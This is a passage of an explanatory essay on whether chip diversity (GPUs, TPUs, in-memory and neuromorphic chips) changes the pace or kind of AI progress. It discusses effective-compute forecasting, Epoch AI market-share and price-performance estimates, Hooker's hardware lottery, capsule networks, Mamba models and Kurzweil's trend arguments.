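# Does hardware diversity, including neuromorphic chips, affect AI capability trends?

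## What hardware diversity is and how it could affect AI capability

Hardware diversity in artificial intelligence (AI) means the number of chip designs in use and how evenly AI work is divided among them. Most AI today runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable parallel chips originally designed for computer graphics. Google and Amazon have developed competing chips for their own data centres, some start-ups build chips only for language models, and several research groups and companies work on neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain. All of these chips are accelerators, which carry out a narrow class of calculations, here those of neural networks, faster than a general-purpose processor can.

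This competition could affect how soon AI capabilities arrive, and also which abilities and types of model people build. If a new chip halves the cost of computing, a developer may be able to train this year the same model it would otherwise have trained next year. If a neglected type of network became much cheaper to run, researchers might develop it further, and the result might be good at different things from today's models. Either effect can occur without the other. A chip could bring every milestone forward by a year without changing the kind of AI people build, while a very low-power chip in a hearing aid could make a new kind of product possible without changing when anything else arrives.

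### What the chips have to do

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. During training, chips repeatedly run examples through the network, measure the error and adjust every weight slightly. This usually takes weeks on thousands of chips at once. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to go through the weights again for each one.

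In both cases most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers together. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), finds that moving the data increasingly limits performance more than the arithmetic does. A chip's performance therefore depends not only on how fast it multiplies but also on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from its memory per second.

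For example, suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and runs on a chip that reads 4 trillion bytes per second. The chip can read all the weights 40 times a second, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens per second, and the multiplying circuits are idle most of that time. The usual remedy is to process many requests together in a batch, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. With 50 users in the batch, the chip can produce up to 2,000 tokens per second, although each user still gets at most 40.

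Batching can make requests wait for one another, and the chip must store and read a separate record of the text so far (the key-value cache) for each request. With long documents and many users, these records can take up a great deal of memory and bandwidth. Training suffers much less from this problem because it processes large amounts of text at once and is usually limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A chip can therefore be excellent for training but mediocre at answering a single user quickly, so there is room for more than one chip design.

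### The families of chip

GPUs contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Recent ones also have circuits for matrix multiplication and stacks of fast memory next to the processor. Their strength is that researchers can program them to run almost any new network. Nvidia, an American company, designs most GPUs used for AI.

Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) gives up some of that flexibility. Its core is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so data fetched once from memory can be used in many multiplications. Amazon's Trainium is a similar in-house accelerator. Xu and colleagues note that the energy advantage of such chips shrinks when the work doesn't fit the regular shapes their designers assumed.

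Some chips store a model's weights in fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic. Reading the weights then takes far less time, and a single user gets answers much sooner. But this memory is small, so a large model has to be split across many chips.

A more extreme design builds one model's weights into the circuit itself. The chip then has no weights to load, but a new model requires a new chip.

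In-memory computing does arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights, so the weights don't have to move. Many versions use analogue signals. Voltages enter a grid of memory cells, each cell's resistance represents a weight, and the currents add up to the result. According to Xu and colleagues, converting between analogue and digital signals can cancel the energy saving for the whole system.

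Neuromorphic chips also keep memory beside computation, and they usually compute only when a signal arrives. Many run spiking neural networks, whose units accumulate input over time and communicate by brief, discrete signals. The chips use very little energy when few signals arrive, so they are better suited to always-on sensors than to dense, continuous calculation.

### The accounting that forecasters use

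Forecasters usually treat the question of pace through a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They break it into three factors:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic progress

Price-performance is computing performance per dollar spent on chips. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Suppose developers triple their spending, new chips give 1.5 times the computation per dollar, and new methods reach the same result with half the computation. Effective compute then rises ninefold (3 × 1.5 × 2).

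Higher spending accounts for most of the growth so far in the computation used to train frontier language models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows this computation growing fivefold a year since 2020 while the cost of training grew 3.5-fold, so computation per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year. An older Epoch AI analysis, cited in *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), similarly attributes only 27% of the growth in training computation to better chips, with about 40% from larger numbers of chips and 33% from longer training.

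A new chip enters the formula most directly through price-performance. Epoch AI calculates that training computation, growing fivefold a year, doubles every 5.2 months. If a new chip gave twice the computation per dollar and were available tomorrow in any quantity, with all else unchanged, developers would reach each level of training computation 5.2 months earlier. A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, so they would reach each level about 17 months earlier. The head start is shorter if one includes algorithmic progress, because effective compute grows faster than training computation alone. These are one-off shifts. A new family of chips would make AI progress permanently faster only if it kept improving faster than GPUs do.

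A rival chip might also raise spending by letting developers buy capacity they want but cannot get. Demand exceeds supply, but the shortage is mostly in manufacturing and memory rather than chip design. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. Another design that needs the same factories and memory mainly changes who gets the scarce supply. A chip that didn't need high-bandwidth memory would avoid one bottleneck. Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, avoid the TSMC bottleneck because American export controls pushed the company into a separate manufacturing chain.

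The least obvious way hardware diversity could affect AI capability is through algorithmic progress. Researchers find better algorithms partly by trying them out, so cheaper computation lets them run more trials. They also run those trials on the chips they have, so a method that suits those chips will look better than one that does not. Algorithmic progress therefore depends on hardware, although the formula treats its three factors as independent.

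The formula for effective compute has no term for some things a new chip might change. Two chips with equal computation per dollar count the same even if one produces results ten times sooner. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and must finish each one before starting the next, so the faster chip could cut its work from a working day to an hour. Energy appears only as part of the cost, if at all, although a data centre may have money to spare but be unable to get more power from the grid. A leading AI chip also draws about 1,000 watts, too much for anything that runs on a small battery. Because the formula yields a single number, a forecaster who tracked only effective compute might not notice if some chip made it practical to build a model that kept learning from experience.

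### How diverse AI hardware is now

Counting chip designs overstates hardware diversity. Epoch AI catalogues over 180 accelerators, but diversity depends on how much of the world's AI work each of them does. To compare them, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A seventh-generation TPU equals about 2.3 H100s on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

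By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of the chips by number. Google came second. On an earlier page from 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's share at "over 60%", with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Between the two estimates, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. That change alone raises every other supplier's share, so the two figures are not evidence of growing concentration.

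The January 2026 tables give a rougher idea of the smaller shares. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated shipments of about 832,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 183,000 from Google, 169,000 from the American chip designer AMD, 132,000 from Amazon and 45,000 from Huawei. These estimates put Nvidia's share at 61%, Google's at 13% and Amazon's at 10%, though Amazon's now looks too high. A standard measure in economics, the effective number of competitors, is the inverse of the sum of the squared shares. Here it is about 2.4, which means the market was about as concentrated as one split equally between two or three firms.

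Google's part has grown a lot since then. Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPU and coordinates its production, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Somala and You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. By comparison, the total computing capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Juniewicz and You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A single quarter can be misleading when a new model arrives, but quarterly TPU shipments also grew more than tenfold over two years.

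The number of chip designs is growing too. Google used to release a new TPU every two years, but in 2026 it released two at once and in November announced two more variations, one for confidential work and one for very long inputs. Google's chip chief, Amin Vahdat, told The Straits Times in *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* that "the future is going to be about specialisation", but conceded that the two newest are reconfigurations, not new silicon. Customers include Apple, Meta and Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September that Broadcom had also begun to ship OpenAI's first chip of its own. In the same article, Broadcom's chief executive claims that the newest inference TPU at least matches Nvidia's latest GPU, though Broadcom has a commercial interest in saying so.

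All these shares are based on counts of operations, which can badly misrepresent inference performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while capacity measured in operations alone grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied 50% of peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of this agent capacity. The seventh-generation TPU supplied about 14% of agent capacity. AI hardware therefore looks less diverse when measured by agent capacity than by operations. But the index is calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model,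 Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput.

A more important reason not to overstate hardware diversity is that the main AI chips do the same kind of computation. GPUs, TPUs, Trainium and Ascend differ in layout, memory and software, but they all multiply matrices and suit the same general type of network. The five designers that Epoch AI tracks (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, and all of their chips that it counts belong to this group. Its totals do not include neuromorphic and in-memory chips, which differ most from the standard design. A shift from Nvidia to Google can change prices, and therefore the pace of progress, but it seems much less likely to change the kind of AI that people build.

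### Four views

Researchers, forecasters and chip companies disagree on both questions, and most take one of four positions. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the success of an AI idea depends partly on the available chips, so a good idea can fail merely because it does not suit the hardware. She calls this the hardware lottery. Forecasters who extrapolate from past data tend to think new chips only continue a trend of falling costs that their forecasts already include. Many neuromorphic researchers expect brain-like chips to use far less energy and to give AI abilities that current systems lack. Companies that build chips only for language models say much faster and cheaper inference will speed up AI without any change in the type of model.

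## The view that available chips decide which AI ideas succeed

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google Brain, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available software and chips rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker argues that researchers judge ideas by running trials. Each trial needs a chip that does the idea's calculations quickly, and software in which someone can write the idea down without months of extra work. If either is missing, the idea looks worse than it is. Many conditions have to hold for an idea to succeed, and it fails if even one does not. Her main historical example is neural networks, which lacked suitable chips for decades. She also points out that from the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI researchers built systems out of logical rules, and the field's favourite programming languages,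 LISP and Prolog, were very good for logical rules but awkward for neural networks.

The second step concerns which chips companies choose to build. By Hooker's account, a design makes commercial sense only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers aim at calculations that customers already need and will keep needing. Matrix multiplication is the safest choice. Even useful features can be slow to arrive. For example, deleting the individual weights that matter least is an effective way to shrink a neural network, but it leaves irregular gaps in the tables of numbers, and chips built for full tables benefit little from those gaps. Hooker expected chip designers to fix this within a few generations because the industry already agreed that it wanted smaller networks, but an idea without customers lacks that support.

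From this she concludes that hardware specialisation puts researchers who depart from the mainstream at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a conventional network and an unusual one each take 100 days to train on a general-purpose processor. A new accelerator then trains the conventional network in one day and the unusual one in 50. Both train faster than before, but a researcher can now test 50 conventional ideas in the time it takes to test one unusual idea.

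If Hooker is right, more varied hardware would change the kind of AI people build, but only if the new chips are efficient at different calculations. She worries that splitting the market among many specialised chips will make progress more uneven, since each chip needs its own expert programmers. She wants researchers to be able to try new combinations of chip, software and algorithm cheaply. That means reconfigurable chips, programming languages that work across designs, and steady public and private funding for neuromorphic, analogue and optical hardware that has no immediate market.

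Any effect on the pace of progress would come late. Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials, and researchers would then have to work out what to run on it. The benefit would also depend on whether today's methods run into a limit. She offers the brain as a reason to suspect that other methods exist, because it learns from far fewer labelled examples than a neural network needs, uses about as much energy as an electric shaver, and can learn new skills without losing old ones. But she says these comparisons do not show that deep learning is a dead end, and she leaves open how far future algorithms will depart from it.

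### Capsule networks

Hooker's main modern example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, which shows how strongly it has detected a feature. A capsule outputs several numbers, which can also describe the feature's position, size or angle. Capsules for parts, such as a nose and a mouth, each predict what the whole face should look like. If the predictions agree, the network sends more of those capsules' output to the face capsule. The design was meant to help the network recognise an object even after it had been turned or shifted.

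*Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) describes the operations in a small capsule network that reads handwritten digits. The network has 1,152 lower capsules and ten upper ones, one for each digit. It first multiplies each lower capsule's output by a separate small matrix for each digit, which gives 11,520 predictions of 16 numbers each. It then runs three rounds of routing. Each round turns a set of scores into shares, adds up the predictions for each digit weighted by those shares, and "squashes" each total so that its length stays below one. The network then compares each prediction with its digit's total and adjusts the scores for the next round.

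These steps are a poor match for a GPU or TPU. The predictions for a single image come to 184,320 numbers, and the chip has to go through them again in every round while doing very little arithmetic on each. The matrices are also tiny. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) describes a later version in which each capsule holds a four-by-four matrix, and another four-by-four matrix links each pair of capsules in neighbouring layers. Multiplying two such matrices takes 64 multiplications on 32 numbers, or two per number, while multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications on two million numbers, or 500 per number. The matrix circuits in accelerators are built for large matrices, and with tiny ones they spend most of their time waiting for data. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, leaves less arithmetic capacity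 idle because it has far less to begin with.

*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes how its authors ran into this problem in their own research on capsules. They could make the operations reasonably efficient on a CPU, but not on accelerators, where speed depends on kernels, small programs that specialists tune by hand for one operation. Nobody had written kernels for capsules. A compiler could generate them automatically, but even for an ordinary, well-understood operation, an hour's search with one compiler produced code that ran eight times slower than it should have. The easiest and fastest option was to rewrite the capsule operations as a series of standard ones, but this meant copying and rearranging about 100 times more data than the calculation needed. Barham and Isard concluded that the field was getting better at running five-year-old benchmarks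 while making new ideas harder to explore.

So the unusual design did run more slowly, but not only because of the chips. By changing only the code, Nair and Jiang made training 2.2 times faster and inference 3.8 times faster than in the most popular public version they could find. Some of the gain came from fixing ordinary code that was inefficient.

The case of capsule networks does not show that a better idea lost. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested 121 variants and found that the networks did not build wholes out of parts. Routing between capsules is supposed to respond to the image, but it hardly changed from one image to another. In deeper networks the training signal also faded, so many capsules became inactive. In one network, only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were still active. A faster chip would fix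 neither problem. The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues could find classified about 60% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, while transformers and conventional image networks reached 90% or more.

Mitterreiter and colleagues examined only one way of building capsules, so researchers with faster experiments might have found and fixed these faults sooner. But one could make the same argument about any idea that failed.

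### Adding generality to the winning chips

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg restated Hooker's view more recently on *Computer Architecture Today*, the blog of the chip designers' professional group SIGARCH. Both work at Google DeepMind, though they say the opinions are their own. They put more emphasis than Hooker on researchers' habit of rewriting whatever problem they have as a chain of matrix multiplications, so that they can use decades of compiler work and chip design. Nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be rewritten this way without losing something. Meanwhile, the methods that fit the chips succeed, and companies build the next chips around them, which widens the gap between these methods and the rest. For financial reasons, companies are also much more likely to try an idea that runs on accelerators they already own than one that needs a new chip.

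Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg see two obvious responses. Funders could support many kinds of machine, or the industry could commit fully to the winning kind and make it as cheap and widely available as possible. They prefer a middle course of keeping the winning chips but making them more general and easier to program. Their precedent is the GPU, which Nvidia made programmable enough for scientific work, and this later allowed researchers to train neural networks on it. They consider a new accelerator already too specialised if it can't adapt to run new approaches as they emerge.

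Making chips more flexible is probably the most practical proposal on Hooker's side of the debate. It would let researchers try a wider range of ideas without more diverse hardware, since everyone could keep using much the same chips. But the circuits that make a chip flexible take up space and power that could have gone to matrix multiplication, and customers have little reason to pay for them until someone finds a valuable use for them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg acknowledge this chicken-and-egg problem and call their route the hardest. They suggest that machine learning could help by searching for chips and algorithms that work well together.

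*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) takes that suggestion much further. It proposes an automated process that designs a new chip for each purpose, so the process provides the flexibility and each chip can stay specialised. It would test this by checking whether such designs beat the best conventional accelerator at least twofold on varied inference work. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) favours specialised chips over general ones. It argues that algorithms and chips shape each other even when nobody plans it, so engineers might as well do it deliberately and fit algorithms to the physics of the circuit. That would require new algorithms as well as new chips, and the people designing each would have to know the other in detail.

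### The bitter lesson

The usual reply to Hooker draws on *The Bitter Lesson* by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, deep search defeated programs that encoded expert understanding. Search and self-play did the same in Go 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course.

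Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg lay out an argument for a common hardware platform, although they don't accept it. In this argument, deep learning leads because it kept improving with more computation, not because of luck. A common platform then helps everyone, since each improvement to the chip or its software benefits all users, and ideas compete on roughly equal terms when they run on the same machine. The platform also extends beyond one company's products. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) compares GPUs from four vendors and finds that their designs have converged over 15 years.

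Sutton's essay does not go quite this far. He identifies search and learning as the methods that can keep growing, never mentions matrix multiplication, and notes that the chess victory relied on special hardware. He also treats computation as one thing that steadily gets cheaper, while Hooker argues that some calculations get cheaper much faster than others.

Suppose two methods, A and B, improve equally with each extra trillion operations. On the available chip, A runs at 50% of the maximum speed and B at 5%. The same budget then pays for ten times as many operations with A, so A gets better results and looks like the method that scales. The bitter lesson correctly predicts that A will win. Hooker would predict this too, but would add that B might have won on a different chip. Because both views predict the same winner, the success of deep learning can't show which view is right. Comparing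 A and B on the same chip also favors A, although such a comparison is fair to two methods that both consist of large matrix multiplications.

The stronger part of the reply is that engineers who spend years on a new kind of chip are not improving the one that everybody uses. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg answer that a single algorithm can be worth as much as decades of hardware progress. They estimate that chips became about 30,000 times faster between 1980 and 2020, and that the k-d tree, a method of searching for similar items, gave a speed-up of about the same size. If the common platform shut out even one idea like that, the loss could exceed the gain from everyone working on the same machine.

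### Models shaped to fit GPUs

Recent model designs are a better test of this view than capsules, because some of them fit GPUs poorly at first and later changed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, fit GPUs well from the start. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one word at a time. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, such a network needs its result for word 999 before it can begin on word 1,000, so training time grows with the length of the text even if processors are plentiful. A transformer uses attention, which compares every word with every other. A 1,000-word text requires about a million comparisons, but a GPU can do them in parallel as matrix multiplications.

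Hardware decided one of the choices in the transformer's design. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani and colleagues (2017) considered two ways for the model to compare words, which needed similar amounts of computation in theory. They explain that they chose the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, because existing matrix-multiplication code made it much faster and let it use less memory. The alternative had worked better when the lists were long, but dividing each dot product by the square root of the list's length was enough to deal with this disadvantage.

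Engineers can also leave a model as it is and rewrite only the code that runs it. FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, works through the table of comparisons in blocks that fit in a GPU's small, fast on-chip memory, which reduces slow transfers to and from the main memory. The model's output stays the same apart from rounding. This kind of adaptation takes engineering time but doesn't change the underlying idea.

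Mixture-of-experts models also skip weights. They divide parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Unlike the scattered deletions that Hooker discussed, this leaves each expert as a full matrix that a GPU can multiply efficiently. The unused experts still take up memory, so the best design depends on the chip's limits. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) draws on a search of 1,942 designs for small devices and finds that the best share of experts to activate depends on which hardware limit applies.

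State-space models are the most revealing case. They process a text in order and keep a fixed-size summary of it, called the state. At each token, the model scales down the old state slightly and adds information from the new token. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of comparisons a transformer makes grows with the square of the length. The best-known family is Mamba, now in its third version.

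The best way to run the first version depends heavily on the chip. *The Hyperscale Lottery* (Geens, De Schouwer and colleagues, 2026) measured its state update on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The GPU handled 585 tokens per second when it processed them one after another, and about 18,000 with a parallel method that does 58% more arithmetic. The paper also modelled a small chip of the kind found in portable devices, on which the one-at-a-time method was slightly faster. Operation counts alone would predict that the parallel method is slower on the GPU, and would misjudge the two methods' relative speed by a factor of about 50.

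Unlike the parallel method and FlashAttention, Mamba-2 changed the model itself. Mamba-1 lets different parts of the state fade at different rates, while Mamba-2 makes a whole block fade at one shared rate, which lets a GPU's matrix circuits do most of the computation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), who include Mamba-2's designers Tri Dao and Albert Gu, acknowledge in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for simpler and faster training.

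Mamba-3 then improved the model by fitting it to the chip, using circuits that otherwise stand idle while a model writes text. Lahoti and colleagues replaced the simple state update with a matrix multiplication that does up to four times as much arithmetic at about the same speed. In tests with models of 1.5 billion weights, this version scored 2.2 percentage points higher on average than a transformer and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2.

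Mamba-3's extra arithmetic slows it down on small devices, according to Geens and colleagues. When a chip processes a prompt for a single user, it has no idle circuits to do the extra arithmetic, so the work takes longer. On their modelled small chip, Mamba-3 with 880 million weights took 22% longer per token than Mamba-2 and used 28% more energy. With 15 million weights, it took 48% longer. They call this the hyperscale lottery, because researchers now adapt models to the needs of large data centres. Their figures come from simulation, and they don't weigh the added accuracy against the delay. Lahoti and colleagues also describe a simpler version of Mamba-3 without the extra arithmetic. Mamba-2 ran about 10% faster than Mamba-1 on the modelled small chip, so a change made for GPUs doesn't always hurt performance on other hardware.

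Mamba's history fits neither side perfectly. The idea suited GPUs badly, but it survived because its inventors reshaped it. Lahoti and colleagues report that several large models now mix Mamba-2 or similar layers with attention and match pure transformers much more efficiently. *Mamba-Family State-Space Model Kernels on a Programmable CGLA* (2026) lists several accelerators designed around Mamba, which add support for operations beyond matrix multiplication. But these designs came after Mamba had proved itself on GPUs, which is the order of events that Hooker describes. An idea that needed special hardware to show any promise would not have got that far.

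### What would have happened on other chips

To show that a better idea lost because of hardware, researchers would have to develop it and its rival with equal effort, each on a chip that suits it, and compare the results. Almost nobody can do this, because the chip that would suit the losing idea usually doesn't exist and the winning idea has had years of tuning by thousands of people. Hooker concedes that the comparison is hard even to model.

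Comparing results per operation, instead of per hour or per dollar, removes part of the problem. A method that learns as much as a transformer from each operation but runs ten times slower may well have lost the hardware lottery. But the comparison still favours whichever method has been tuned more. And if the slower method is too expensive to run at large scale, nobody will know whether its results hold at that scale.

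As a result, both sides can explain almost any outcome. Believers in the hardware lottery can say that any failed idea never had the right chip, and believers in the bitter lesson can say that any successful idea scaled best. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues more cautiously that the hardware lottery affected which ideas could become cheap, fast and convenient enough to dominate research. In its view, this doesn't make the transformer's success empty or show that the alternatives were superior.

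Recent evidence supports that modest version well. Chips influenced the choice of attention, the use of experts and the form of the state in Mamba, and in Mamba's case the disadvantage for small devices can be roughly quantified. The larger claim, that different chips would by now have produced a different and better kind of AI, remains a guess. The best evidence for it would be an idea that researchers neglected for years and that succeeded once suitable hardware appeared for an unrelated reason. Neural networks on GPUs are the one major example, but better software and more data arrived at around the same time.

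## The view that new chips only continue an existing trend

Even if different chips would have produced a different kind of AI, AI might still improve at much the same pace. Many forecasters expect engineers to invent better chips but think these will barely change that pace. Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century, and engineers have replaced the underlying technology several times in that period, so a curve fitted to the past already includes the effect of new designs. Anyone who extends the curve and then adds more for a promising new chip counts the same progress twice.

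On this view, a new chip should be compared with the chips on sale when it arrives. Suppose a company promises a chip in five years with ten times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, which is Epoch AI's latest estimate, ordinary chips will by then offer 7.3 times as much performance per dollar as today's. The new chip would offer only 1.4 times as much as those chips, a lead of about nine months.

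### A century of changing technologies

The best-known version of the argument is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which plots the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, from the calculators used in the American census of 1890 to the personal computers of his day. Kurzweil calls Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, "not the first, but the fifth paradigm to provide accelerating price-performance". It followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argues that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it nears its limits. A new technology then takes over, and this succession "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential".

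In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) explained why a replacement technology tends to be ready in time. He recalls that engineers in the mid-1970s warned that chips, with details only three micrometres across, were close to their limits. Research laboratories had had remedies for years, and companies paid to develop them once the established process ran into trouble. He complained that people giving similar warnings in 1996 were ignoring "new contenders, waiting on lab benches to step in should the leader fall". By this reasoning, rival technologies sustain the existing trend, so they give no reason to expect a steeper one.

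Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to brain-like hardware. He thought neural-network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, particularly on analogue circuits. He counted this saving as about six years of ordinary progress in his projection.

Long-run data fit the argument fairly well. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes a series in which performance per dollar grew about tenfold every five years between 1940 and 2014. That is nearly 60% a year, through several changes of technology, and is fairly close to Epoch AI's 49% for recent AI chips. But much of the series comes from Moravec's own data, so it is not independent evidence for his argument.

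Kurzweil also made the bolder claim that progress was speeding up. He estimated that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. So by his own account, the pace changed as one technology replaced another. He expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second by about 2023. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 175 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of what he expected. Moravec expected about $1,000 to buy 100 trillion instructions per second during the 2020s. His forecast has roughly come true if 8-bit operations count as instructions, but they are much simpler than the instructions he had in mind.

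Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil correctly predicted which technology would come next. Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to spread through ordinary chips within about a decade. Kurzweil's candidates included nanotubes, optical computing and DNA. AI chips still use silicon transistors, although the stacked memory beside the chips is a modest form of the three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil also predicted. The trend continued mostly because engineers kept improving the old technology, so the trend seems more reliable than the explanation for it.

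### How AI forecasts use the trend

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was for several years the most influential forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of this, then when somebody could afford it. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, she spent most of her time on the computation estimate and relatively little on hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it reached a limit. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her assumptions with those of other forecasters, lists a single halving time for the whole period from 2025 to 2100. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also has a single component for hardware price-performance, regardless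 of chip type.

Cotra's main prediction, a date around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Her hardware assumption was not far off. She assumed the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and on AI chips it now halves every 1.7 years. She was much further off on spending, which she assumed would double every two years from 2025 for the largest training run. The cost of frontier training has recently grown 3.5-fold a year, doubling in under seven months. A more accurate spending assumption would therefore have improved her forecast much more than a more accurate hardware assumption.

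The clearest defence of using one trend for all chips is in Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, the hardware forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Dean extended an earlier Epoch AI estimate that chip efficiency grows 1.35-fold a year, checked it against Nvidia's announced and rumoured products, and applied it to all companies' chips. He reasoned that Nvidia makes most of them and that others, such as Google's TPUs, come from the same factories, so their performance "should rely on highly correlated upstream factors such as TSMC's manufacturing process advances".

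Dean even allowed for a wave of specialised inference chips in 2027, designed partly by AI. He thought they would raise the average efficiency of that year's chips to 2.4 times that of an H100, instead of 2.2 times. At the growth rate he used, the difference equals three to four months of growth.

His reasoning works well for TPUs and Trainium but less well for in-memory or neuromorphic chips, whose promised gains would come from moving less data or doing fewer calculations rather than mainly from better manufacturing.

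### What a dollar has bought since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it added up the peak performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, and divided the total by what buyers had paid, so models that sold more count for more. It defined performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher merely because it uses shorter numbers.

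Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, because buyers mostly kept buying the same generation of Nvidia chips. It then roughly doubled each year as most spending shifted to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.

A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is close to 49% a year. Some of the new chips in this trend are GPUs with new parts. When Epoch AI introduced its database of AI hardware, it reported that the raw speed of GPUs had grown only about 20% a year, with further gains from circuits built for matrix multiplication and from shorter number formats.

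At the end of 2025, performance per dollar varied widely between suppliers. Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, Amazon's Trainium2 delivered 4.38 times, and Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.88 times. On these figures, the TPU delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300.

Part of that gap comes from how Epoch AI had to price the chips. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its price includes a large profit. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. If Nvidia and Google had identical chips, but Nvidia charged customers $30,000 for one and Google paid its partners $12,000, Google's would score 2.5 times higher. Epoch AI warns that its method makes TPU and Trainium look better than they would at the price an outside buyer would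 pay. Google does save that money and can spend it on more chips. But if everyone else switched to TPUs, Google and its partner Broadcom would presumably want a profit on those sales too.

The advantage also shrinks when Nvidia releases a new generation. In the third quarter of 2024, when the TPU v6e first appears in Epoch AI's data, it offered about 5.5 times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold. Five quarters later, it offered 2.5 times. Dean found a smaller gap in spending on whole servers. He estimated that in 2024 Google paid about $22,000 for each H100-equivalent it added, while Microsoft, which bought almost only Nvidia chips, paid $39,000. For 2025, he projected $20,000 for Google and $23,000 for Microsoft.

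### Converting a gain into time

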